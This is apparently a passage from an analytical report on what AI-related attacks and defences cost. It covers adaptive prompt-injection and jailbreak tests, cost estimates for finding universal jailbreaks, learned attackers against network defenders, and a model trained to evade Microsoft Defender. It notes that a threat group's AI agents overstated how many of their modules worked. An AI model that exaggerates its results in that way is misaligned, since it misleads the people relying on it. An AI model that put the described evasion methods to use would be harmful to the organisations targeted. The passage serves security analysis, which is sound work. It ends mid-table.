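*Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes work closer to adapting an attack to one target. Coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three published defences, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks to suit them. Attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%. It now looks as if adaptive attacks can be automated against at least some defences whose code the attacker can read, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that they could not be.

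### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Developers usually keep changing a defence until the attacks they know about fail, so a good score on those attacks partly measures how well they tuned the defence to the test. An attacker sees the finished defence and can look for what the developers overlooked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the twelve language-model defences mentioned earlier, blame evaluations that rely on a fixed list of hostile messages or on weak search methods not designed for the defence.

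Automated tests show the same effect with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that five defences kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but an automated adaptive attack succeeded more often against all of them except Progent. Defences based on system-level principles tended to hold up better. They can limit what the agent is able to do, so they rely less on a model recognising hostile text.

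*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested recent language models as both attackers and defenders. Three attackers faced three defenders across 21 scenarios, in 945 battles. The attacker saw how the defender responded and could change its approach, while the defender started afresh each time. Attackers succeeded in 0–1% of battles in the first round and in 7.9–16.8% within 15 rounds.

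That rise doesn't by itself show that adapting helped, because fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. The two figures show that a single-round test can badly understate what a persistent attacker will achieve, whether or not the attacker learns from earlier tries.

Average success rates hid large differences between defenders. In a conference abstract with slightly different totals, Jain and colleagues report overall attack success rates of 8.3% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4.

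The researchers also tested a defence in six scenarios, adding one paragraph about provenance, meaning where information comes from. Successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270, though the benefit varied between tasks. The paragraph takes very little effort to write and adds only a few tokens to each message.

Adapting an attack doesn't always gain much. In *AgentDyn* (2026), researchers designed adaptive attacks by hand for three models from 2025.

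| Model | Best fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 3.0% |

They conclude that attacks currently lag behind defences in this area. That may be true, but an attack can also fail because the testers didn't find a good one. *APEX* (2026), which presents another defence, faced this problem when it tried AutoDojo's automated attack on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attack did little better than the original attacks and put too little pressure on the defence, so *APEX* left that setting out of its adaptive tests. It limits the finding to that attack and model.

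A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much. In the same tests, a rival defence called StackOne stopped more attacks when the attackers adapted, but it rejected more legitimate work.

### Different standards of proof

Published research may make defences look weaker than they are. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, points out that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system less useful. In the notation used earlier, the attack paper makes a "there exists" claim and the defence paper makes an implicit "for every" claim.

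Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. At security conferences the ratio was about two to one. These counts depend on the surveys' topics, since a survey of one type of attack will cite many attack papers. They also leave out defences that companies use but don't publish, which Zhang gives as another reason the public record leans towards attacks.

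The double standard is partly justified, because a single break refutes a claim that a defence is robust under the test's conditions. But a test that gives the attacker the defence's code and parameters is weak evidence of what an attack would cost an outsider. Most of the benchmarks above give the attacker more access than the operator of a commercial filter would.

### What it costs to get past a 2026 chatbot's safeguards

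Running the same attacks on several products and reporting the price avoids some of these problems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, did this for four leading models. The researchers built a toolkit that automatically recombines known techniques, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that get past the safeguards on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

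| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested, $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The most resistant models thus cost at least 240 times as much to break as the least resistant. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It doesn't say how much the developers spent, so we can't compare their spending with the attackers'. But the range is good evidence that defenders can greatly raise attackers' costs, at least against known techniques.

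The prices depend on how the researchers calculate them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report, warns against simply dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. Suppose testers spend $10,000 and find 100 jailbreaks, an average of $100 each. If the jailbreaks are unrelated, an attacker might expect to find one for about $100. But if all 100 are small variations on one idea that took $8,000 to discover, an attacker who needs just one will have to spend about $8,000. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost of finding the first jailbreak.

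Errors in judging the answers also affect the price, because missed successes make a model look more expensive to break than it is. When people checked the automated evaluator's verdicts on Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found it had missed 21 of the 85 answers they labelled positive.

Labour is again the main cost left out. The prices are for a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which specialists built. Some of the techniques came from public forums and code repositories, so part of that work is available to anyone. An expert who learns from each result would do better, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

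According to a FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, breaking one model's protection against a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours, while other harmful subjects took about ten minutes. At $15,000 for a month of 160 hours, the labour would cost roughly $470 for the biological requests and $16 for the others. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against biological requests. A company can evidently make attacks take thirty times as much labour on the subject it concentrates on, while other subjects remain cheap to attack.

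### Matches between AI attackers and AI defenders

In an attack/defence competition, each team protects its own computer while trying to break into its opponent's identical one. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches on a commercial training platform. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The weaknesses were in ordinary software rather than in a trained model, so the study measures whether AI is better at attacking or defending.

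| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a weakness and kept all services available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders had a much higher success rate than attackers when any repair counted as a success. But they often changed settings that had nothing to do with the weakness and disrupted the services they were meant to protect. When a repair also had to keep those services fully available, the defenders' success rate fell below the attackers', though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

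Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, but their study is too small to rule out a large advantage for attackers. The 95% confidence interval for the attackers' lead runs from −14 to +22 percentage points, or from −4 to +30 under the strictest definition of defence.

The comparison also depends on how a successful defence is defined. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines (72%), but only 15% of machines met the strictest definition. The 72% figure suits an owner who cares only about intrusions, but it is too generous for one who also needs uninterrupted service and lasting repairs.

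Defenders had the administrator's password for their machine, while attackers had only a network address. The time limit probably hurt attackers more, because a full break-in takes several steps. People also had to redirect agents that got stuck. Model fees averaged $4.88 per match for one team and $3.57 for the other, but the researchers didn't separate the fees for attack and defence, so the study can't show which was cheaper. The researchers urge defenders to adopt the agent software, and several of them work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes it.

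### Learned attackers against trained network defenders

An attacker can also train a model to beat an automated network defender. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained such a model in a simulated company network with 13 machines. The attacker starts on one user's computer and tries to disrupt a critical server. The defender can inspect machines, remove malicious programs, set up decoys or restore machines to a safe state, though restoring a machine also interrupts honest users.

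Potteiger and colleagues tested two strong defenders. CardiffUni won the competition for which the simulation was built, and KEEP is a newer design for handling different network layouts. Both completely stopped the two scripted attackers that developers normally use in training. The researchers then trained new attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In some versions, the attacker could also flood a machine with traffic or use a stealthier break-in that the defender detected 10% of the time instead of 95%.

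The next table shows the share of time steps in which the learned attacker disrupted the server. Each figure is an average over 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Attacker's abilities | CardiffUni | KEEP | KEEP after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding added | 61% | 43% | 0% |
| Stealth added | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| Both added | 67% | 63% | 0% |

A learned attacker with only the original abilities disrupted CardiffUni's server two-thirds of the time, though it could do nothing that the scripted attackers couldn't. CardiffUni had learned to stop two particular opponents, and its perfect record against them was a poor guide to how it would do against others. KEEP generalised to a learned attacker with the original abilities, but not to one with new abilities.

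Building a good attacker still took expertise. With the simulation's standard reward, learned attackers reached at most 24% against CardiffUni and 15% against KEEP. The much higher figures in the table needed a reward the researchers designed by hand to credit each stage of an attack. Each training run took 1.25 million simulated steps, and the researchers kept the best of four runs. They don't report how much training the original defenders had, so the two sides' training budgets can't be compared.

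Potteiger and colleagues trained KEEP further against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripted ones, which cut the learned attacker's success rate sharply, to between 0% and 8%. KEEP still stopped the scripted attackers completely, although its average penalty against them rose somewhat. Against one of them, the penalty rose from 14.9 to between 17.8 and 24.9.

But this was again a fixed test, in which the retrained KEEP faced the attackers it had trained against. Nobody trained a new attacker against it. The experiment shows that a defender can recover quickly once it has a good example of the attack, but not how long the recovery would last or which side would spend more over several rounds.

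The simulation also makes the attacker's search unusually easy. The attacker can practise against the exact defender it will later face, and a failed attempt wastes only a fraction of a second of computing. A real intruder would need a copy of the defender and a realistic model of the network around it, or would have to practise on the live network, where staff might notice and call the police. The defender's task is also easier, because it watches 13 machines with a known set of possible actions. In a large company, it would have to pick out an intruder among thousands of employees who install software, mistype passwords and work at odd hours.

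## Commercial malware detection: what training a model against a real product cost

The learned attackers in that simulation practised against the exact defender they would later face. Malware authors can often do much the same, because they can buy the detectors that companies use.

Most of these products protect endpoints, meaning devices such as laptops and servers. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each device, checks files before they run, watches what programs do and sends records to the vendor's cloud service for further analysis. If something looks malicious, the software raises an alert and may also block the program or disconnect the device from the network. Machine-learning models make some of these decisions. BlackBerry (2019), which owned the security company Cylance, describes checking a file in several stages. A parser first extracts features (measurable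 properties of the file), and an algorithm then analyses them.

Later checks can catch what an earlier one misses. One example is a fake recipe application described in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The file's digital signature made it look legitimate at first, but behavioural checks flagged it because few other programs in the organisation had the same signer and its contents looked compressed or encrypted. Cloud analysis then confirmed that it was malicious, and the security software blocked it.

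### From a research model to commercial products

Early attempts to train an attacking model achieved little. In *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train a program that alters malicious Windows files without breaking them. (This is Hyrum Anderson, not the Ross Anderson of the bug hunt.) Their target was a detector they had built themselves from 100,000 files.

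| Attacker | Share of 200 unseen files that got past the detector |
|---|---|
| Random alterations | 13% |
| Trained, with access to the detector's scores | 14% |
| Trained, with yes-or-no verdicts only | 16% |

After training on up to 100,000 malicious files, the best attacker got about six more files out of 200 past the detector than random changes did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers expected their set-up to do better than a real attacker would, because the attacking program and the detector used the same description of each file.

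The altered files also evaded other products to some extent. When Anderson and colleagues submitted twenty of them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on one file, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 31 to 18 out of 63. In that check, 45 engines missed the typical altered file.

Two years later, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, found a much larger gap in a commercial product, Cylance PROTECT, by analysing it themselves. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they developed a reusable change that hid malicious files from the product. The change worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

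The size of the gap is disputed. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% from Cylance's internal tests. It says the method took little effort at either rate and that unsophisticated attackers could use it. BlackBerry denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances.

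Cylance sent customers a patch on 21 July 2019, three days after Skylight Cyber published its findings. The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate its score. The patch made that method much less useful, but the CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still find others by manipulating the remaining features. It advised vendors to keep using conventional detection alongside machine learning.

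A defence can also reveal too much through its ordinary output. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, an e-mail filter that wrote its scores into message headers. Outsiders could collect the scores, build a copy of the classifier and use it to work out which messages would score well. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a Spanish database entry, rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". Both entries describe what an attacker could do, but neither reports how many malicious messages got through.

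### A model trained against Microsoft Defender

Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) gives the best public figures for the cost of training an attacker against a commercial detector. The firm sells tools for simulated attacks, which organisations commission to test their defences. Its researcher Kyle Avery trained an open language model with 7 billion parameters to write malicious programs that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a widely used EDR product, would miss. In a little over 8% of cases, the model produced a program that raised no alert.

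Avery (2025) lists the computing costs in *Training Specialist Models*, the slides for his conference talk. The labour figure below is the three months of work he described to the press multiplied by the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for a specialist. That monthly rate is illustrative and doesn't come from a salary survey.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First training stage | 13 hours on eight H100s (104 GPU-hours) | $250 |
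| Second training stage | 56 hours on eight H100s (448 GPU-hours) | $1,100 |
| Labour | About three months | $45,000 |
| Total | | $46,350 |

Compute cost about $2.45 per GPU-hour. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* (2025) gives a slightly higher total for training, $1,500 to $1,600. Using the slides' figure, compute is 3% of the project's total cost. The exact salary hardly matters, because three months of labour costs more than the compute at any wage above $450 a month. If Avery spent only a third of his time on the project, compute would still be about 8% of the total.

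The total leaves out the software licences, the machines that ran Defender, any training runs that failed, and the development of the original language model, which Outflank obtained for free. The 552 GPU-hours are close to the 500 in the earlier hypothetical example, but they can't be turned into a training-budget ratio without a figure for the compute Microsoft used to train Defender's models.

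General-purpose models did much worse at the same job. Windows Central reports success rates below 1% for Anthropic's Claude and 1.1% for DeepSeek's R1, which is about 100 times as large as the trained model. *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (Mott, 2025) puts DeepSeek below 0.5%. On either figure, the trained model succeeded at least seven times as often as R1. It was still improving when Avery stopped training to save money, so 8% isn't the limit for this approach.

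Outflank says that Avery wrote none of the malicious programs, and concludes that someone could train such a model without knowing how to evade the product. That may be true, but it understates the skill involved. Avery had experience with simulated attacks and spent months building a system to train the model. The work required less knowledge of malware and more of machine learning. He has not published his training code, although much of the software it relies on is openly available.

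### What reuse does to the price

Outflank says generating a program with the trained model costs a fraction of a cent. At one cent per try and an 8% success rate, a program that gets past Defender costs about 12 cents to generate, plus its share of the $46,350, which is spread across all such programs the model writes.

| Successful programs that share the development cost | Cost of each |
|---|---|
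| 1 | $46,350 |
| 100 | $464 |
| 10,000 | $4.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 cents |

A criminal group that keeps such a model to itself has to recover the whole development cost, which takes five attacks at the earlier figure of $10,000 per completed attack. Someone who obtains a finished model pays almost none of that cost. Avery released his model publicly, so later users could benefit from three months of work without paying for it.

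The release also helped defenders. For under $10, a vendor could generate a thousand programs, about 80 of which would have raised no alert in the version of Defender tested. The vendor could study them, train its detector on them and send the improvement to every customer. A secret model stays useful to an attacker for longer because the vendor lacks these examples. Publication therefore lowers the attacker's cost per program but probably shortens the time the programs work.

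### Eight tries in private and eight tries on a live network

Outflank reports that the model did substantially better when it made eight attempts at each task, though the text gives no figure. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of the eight would succeed about 49% of the time.

The true figure is probably below 49%, because programs from one model tend to resemble one another and some tasks are harder than others. It must be above 8%, because repeated tries helped.

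On a live network, staff may detect the attacker and shut them out before they have made eight tries. If each failed program had a 50% chance of leading to this, the attacker would have only about a 15% chance of succeeding first. A failed program may also reach the vendor, which can use it to recognise similar programs at other companies.

The 8% figure understates the attacker's chances in one respect, because some of the model's failures were programs that did not work, which an attacker would discard. Among working programs, the share that raised no alert must have been higher. An attacker who can test those programs privately would also use only the successful ones against the target, although these could still fail on a network with different settings or a newer version of the detector.

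### How far the result reaches

Outflank has a commercial reason to show that endpoint products can be beaten, and its article on the test ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of its tools. The firm also chose the tasks, ran the tests and reported the outcome. This doesn't make the result wrong, and others can examine the released model. The press reports repeat what Avery told journalists before the conference, so they are not independent evidence. They include no response from Microsoft, and Outflank's article includes no retest against a later version of Defender.

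In the same week, though not in response, Microsoft announced Project Ire, an AI agent that takes software apart and decides whether it is malicious (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On a public collection of Windows drivers, 98% of the files it flagged were malicious, and it found 83% of the malicious files. Specialists would otherwise do much of this analysis by hand, so defenders can reduce their labour costs with AI too. But these results come from an existing collection of files, so they don't show how well the agent would detect malware trained to avoid it.

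Avoiding an alert is also only one step in an attack. The intruder still has to get the program onto the device, find something valuable, and steal or damage it, and other software or people may notice along the way. The test is good evidence that one specialist could train a model to get past a leading product some of the time, at a computing cost that many small criminal groups could afford. A completed intrusion would probably cost much more.

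### Whether defenders learn faster

Vendors can record an enormous amount of ordinary activity, an advantage that a compute count leaves out. Luo (2026) argues in *Whetstones* that this advantage outweighs the attacker's. Luo built malware that adapts its behaviour and a detector that learns what normal activity looks like on a machine, then set them against each other on isolated virtual machines. The part of the detector that learns normal activity has only 880,000 parameters and trains in about three minutes on a GPU.

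Microsoft Defender for Linux and three other security tools were running while the malware completed its tasks, and none of them detected it, although Luo had switched off Defender's cloud analysis. Luo's own detector then caught 93% of the malware's activity.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The summary gives 3.84%, but a later comparison of detector versions lists 24.7% for the full version, with the same 93% detection rate. On a machine that records 10,000 harmless events a day, those rates would mean 384 or 2,470 false alarms. An analyst might manage 384 by grouping related alarms, but could hardly manage 2,470.

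According to Luo, the defender has 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data to learn from as the attacker. The defender in the study had 884,000 records of harmless activity, such as a program starting or a connection opening, and could train on them repeatedly without touching a live network. The attacker had to run each version of the malware for ten minutes to find out whether it survived. Luo calls the gap structural and says better algorithms will not shrink it.

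The explanation doesn't show how those numbers produce the estimate, which depends heavily on how many of the attacker's results we count. The study used eight virtual machines and had logged 77 experiments.

| Attacker's results | Defender's records per result |
|---|---|
| 1 (one version in one round) | 884,000 |
| 8 (one round on all eight machines) | 110,500 |
| 77 (every logged experiment) | 11,481 |

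The last two rows roughly match the published range, but the ratio compares different kinds of information. The defender learns a little about normal activity from each harmless record, but nothing directly about the malware. Each result from a live round shows the attacker whether a complete version survived, which is what they want to know. Many of the defender's records were also near-duplicates, since about 95% concerned the same remote log-in program. A ratio of 100,000 in records could therefore be a much smaller ratio in useful information.

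The estimate also assumes that the attacker can learn only on a live network. Avery's training ran entirely on machines he controlled, with seven tries at each of 455 tasks, or 3,185 tries in a single pass. If every try produced a verdict, the defender's 884,000 records would amount to only about 280 per verdict. An attacker with more machines could reduce the ratio further.

Luo's own results show that an attacker may not need much data. In the second generation, the detector destroyed all nine versions of the malware. By the fourth, after Luo let selection alter two previously fixed properties, one version survived all three of its runs, completed its tasks and escaped all six searches. The attacker found this gap with at most 77 results, far less data than the detector had, though Luo's manual change helped.

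The detector also showed weaknesses on outside data. Luo tested it on a public collection of Windows records from a simulated attack on 500 machines. The detector found 82% of attack events on each of two machines in the most conspicuous operation, but only 23% and 42% in the stealthiest. The false alarm rate on other machines was 0% for the period used in training and between 5% and 24% in the following week. Luo attributes the increase to the passage of time, but the rate was highest on the first day of attacks and lower on the next two. Whatever the cause, the defender would have had to keep retraining the detector or accept more false alarms.

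A detector that combines several signals may still catch an attacker who evades one of them. In a separate test of such a detector, malware that evaded the most useful signal still produced unusual events about 9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for ordinary activity. A single unusual event proves little, but the total over a longer period was far above what chance would explain.

Two of the study's other arguments don't depend on the data ratio. Defenders can plant decoys that mislead attackers about what works, and each update to a detector makes some of an attacker's earlier results obsolete. Cylance's quick patch is an example of the second, but Luo did not test decoys. The study recommends spending on these measures and on limiting how malware spreads through a network. It describes ever larger detection models as the one investment where the cost difference favours the attacker. That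 is a striking judgement from someone who believes defenders have the advantage overall, though it rests on one author's laboratory and one family of malware.

### Attackers who test on their own machines

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a group with links to ransomware and data theft that built a private laboratory to test malicious tools against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. AI agents helped write and test nearly 80 modules, but people reviewed the results and directed the next round, so labour was evidently still part of the cost. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* adds that the malware itself contained no AI.

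This counts against Luo's assumption that attackers must learn through live probing, but the group's laboratory was not fully private. An unfamiliar device registered under a Sophos customer's account and raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder. Analysts followed the alerts and found the group's code, notes and test records. A copy of the product that is connected to the vendor's cloud can expose the attacker, while a disconnected copy may lack some of the checks that a real target uses.

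The group's agents first reported a high failure rate and later claimed that nearly all the modules worked. Sophos found that the recorded test results did not necessarily support the later claim. Agents that exaggerate their success would add to an attacker's costs, because the attacker must either check the results or risk using a tool that fails on the target's network.

Wider field data show few AI-related programs reaching customers, but the data are incomplete. Unit 42 collected 405 malicious programs with some connection to AI, including ordinary malware that merely used an AI company's name. Only 12 appeared in the security company's records of customers' devices, and all 12 raised alerts. Seven of the 12 were versions of the same ransomware, so the cases were not independent. Even if they had been, a product that missed 8% of such programs would still catch all 12 about 37% of the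 time.

A vendor also cannot count programs that no one has identified, which are the kind an evasion model is meant to produce. The device records end in June 2025, two months before Avery released his model, so they cannot show whether anyone used it.

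## Field records and surveys: what defending costs a large organisation

Training a detector is only part of the cost of defending an organisation. Once the detector is running, the organisation must screen every item, review the alarms, test and install repairs, and look after old systems that staff may have forgotten. Computers do most of the screening, but people still do much of the rest. A bigger computing budget reduces labour costs only where software can take over the work.

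### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's systems record ten million events a day, such as log-ins and file downloads, and ten of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 830 hours, a full day's work for 104 analysts.

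Most alerts are false alarms because harmless events outnumber malicious ones by a million to one. In the next table, the detection rate stays at 90% and only the false-alarm rate changes.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Hours of review per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 834 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 84 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 1.6 | 47% |

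Catching all ten malicious events instead of nine would add five minutes of work, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would save 750 hours. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the review in the first row costs about $25,000 a day, compared with about $150 for the filter in the earlier example to read ten million messages.

More compute can help here if a second model checks the alarms before people see them. If that model discards 99% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones, the analysts get about 100 false alarms and 8 true ones, which take nine hours to review. But the company now catches only 81% of malicious events, and an attacker can succeed by fooling either model.

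Attackers can also add to the workload. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, argues in its essay *Offense at Scale* that attackers will generate more alerts as AI makes attempts cheaper, and that review by human analysts will start to break down as a result. The essay gives no measurements, but simple arithmetic makes the claim plausible. If each extra alert cost an attacker one cent, triggering 1,000 of them would cost $10 and add 83 hours of review for the defender.

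### How many alarms go unread

Large organisations usually review alerts in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors their systems and responds to attacks. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper from the security training organisation SANS, considers a mid-sized organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day. Giving each alert ten minutes would take nearly 94 analysts a day, each working eight hours without breaks. If alerts arrive seven days a week and each analyst works five, the organisation needs to employ about 131.

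Most organisations employ far fewer than that, so they leave alerts unread. According to the same paper, the 2025 SANS survey of SOCs found that two-thirds of teams could not keep up and that nearly half of all alerts were never investigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC is investigating less than half its alerts every day* (2026) reports a similar result from the Ponemon Institute's 2026 survey, in which most teams missed the majority of their alerts.

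Both figures come from surveys, so they depend on what staff know about their own alerts. Both publications were also paid for by companies with an interest in the subject. TandemTrace sponsored the SANS paper, which argues for combining analysts with AI. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the Ponemon survey. An unread alert isn't necessarily a missed attack, since analysts normally start with the alerts that look most serious.

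According to SANS, analysts spend 80–90% of their time on false alarms. That is lower than the 99.9% in the ten-million-event example, perhaps because other software has already discarded many false alarms and real incidents take longer to investigate. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), a separate survey from December 2025, also found that false alarms were the leading operational burden.

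*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) has better information on staffing. It covers 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations and 69 security executives, surveyed separately. Lack of skilled staff was the most common operational challenge, though only 14% named it. Among the executives, 59% thought that management paid close attention to hiring and retaining SOC staff, compared with 32% of the practitioners. With only 69 executives, the first figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but the gap is too wide to be chance alone.

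When Crowley asked the executives what most limited their ability to fund security priorities, they put staffing first, citing headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced people. He adds that technology budgets move faster than approvals for new staff. A security manager may therefore find it easier to buy a more sensitive detector than to hire the people who would read its alarms.

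AI tools have made little difference to this so far. Although 79% of the practitioners used AI or machine-learning tools, only 36% worked in teams that had made them a defined part of the workflow. Crowley warns that analysts who use the tools informally may accept results they cannot check. His sample leaves out organisations with nobody in such a role, and these probably monitor their systems least.

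None of these surveys measures the total cost of defence. The most common measure of a SOC's work is the number of incidents handled, which 70% of respondents reported. It is also the top measure for setting budgets. That number can rise because the team has improved or because attackers have become more active. It also excludes attacks nobody noticed, which matter most when an attacker has searched for a detector's blind spots.

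### Testing and installing repairs

After someone finds a weakness, the defender still has to remove it everywhere. The best field data on this work cover flaws in ordinary software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, and the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of breaches tracks how quickly organisations fix them. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the 13,000 organisations in the 2026 edition had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

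The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so the recent growth in AI bug-finding doesn't explain the decline. Verizon attributes it to a large increase in the number of flaws to fix. Its breach data come from police forces, incident-response firms and similar bodies, so they leave out breaches that nobody noticed or reported. According to CyberScoop, the study includes more than 22,000 breaches, and attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of those where the first step was known, up from 20% the year before.

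The security company Qualys supplied the study with more than a billion anonymised repair records covering four years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives the totals. An instance is one occurrence of a flaw, so the same flaw on a thousand machines counts as a thousand instances.

| Flaws on CISA's list | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Share still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |
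| Instances still open after 28 days | about 80 million | 184 million |
| Instances closed by then | about 216 million | about 343 million |
| Share repaired before listing | 16.6% | 12.1% |

After 28 days, organisations had closed nearly 60% more instances in 2025 than in 2024, but more than twice as many were still open. About 9% of the 2025 instances, or 47 million, had no near-term prospect of repair.

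Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it held steady at nine days. Verizon's figure is 43 days, probably because it measures the time taken to fix a flaw on every affected machine. If a company fixes a flaw on 900 of its 1,000 machines within nine days and takes six weeks over the rest, most instances close within nine days, but an attacker who needs only one vulnerable machine can still exploit the flaw until the last one is fixed.

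Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, concludes that organisations can't repair flaws any faster at these volumes. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes him saying, "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible." He recommends reducing the number of places attackers can reach. Abbasi blames human review, approvals and the limited periods when staff may change a live system, and calls for automated repair instead. Four years of data can show that organisations have not kept up, but can't establish a permanent limit. Qualys is also a vendor promoting its own model of automated repair, and its records presumably miss machines that no scanning product has examined.

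A weakness in a detector may be faster to fix than a flaw in an operating system. Cylance, for example, sent customers a patch three days after researchers published a method for bypassing its malware detector. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once.

Testing the replacement still takes work, because a retrained model may raise more false alarms. Suppose an update raises the false-alarm rate from 0.001% to 0.002%. With ten million events a day, this adds 100 false alarms and more than eight hours of review each day. But a test on 100,000 harmless events would produce about one false alarm with the old model and two with the new one, too few to reveal the difference. The defender has to either test on millions of realistic events or run the new model alongside the old one for some time before switching.

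### Systems that nobody is watching

A detector can't protect a system it doesn't monitor. In Crowley's survey, 16% of respondents said their SOC covered all the at-risk equipment outside ordinary computing, such as industrial controllers, building systems and smart sensors. Another 29% said it covered some, and the remaining 55% reported no coverage or didn't know. Crowley describes the 55% as organisations without full coverage, but the correct figure is 84%, which includes the 29% with partial coverage.

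Organisations also depend on systems that other companies run. Help Net Security reports that third parties were involved in nearly half the breaches in Verizon's study, and that only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed gaps in their use of a second log-in check on cloud accounts. Half of all findings of weak passwords and badly set permissions took close to eight months to resolve.

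In the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, one overlooked system undid an otherwise prompt response. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, the company learned in March of a serious flaw in a widely used web component and finished its repairs within days, but staff missed one application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut the application down at the end of July.

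Years before the theft, an internal audit had recommended automatic patching tools and an accurate inventory of systems, but Equifax didn't follow the recommendations. The company later paid at least $380 million in compensation. A better detector might have noticed the theft sooner, but only if it monitored the old application. For a company in that position, an accurate inventory may help more than further model training.

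### What AI agents charge to find, exploit and repair a flaw

If AI agents can repair flaws cheaply, defenders might clear some of their backlog without hiring more people. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of attack and repair using smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The benchmark contains 541 contracts or groups of contracts that attackers had robbed, and the researchers recreated the blockchain as it stood at the time of each attack.

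The agents had three tasks. Detection required naming the type of flaw and the faulty function. Exploitation required writing an attack that took money on the recreated blockchain. Patching required writing a repair that stopped the original attack without blocking legitimate past transactions. The table gives the average model fee per case, with the score in brackets.

| Model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
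|---|---|---|---|
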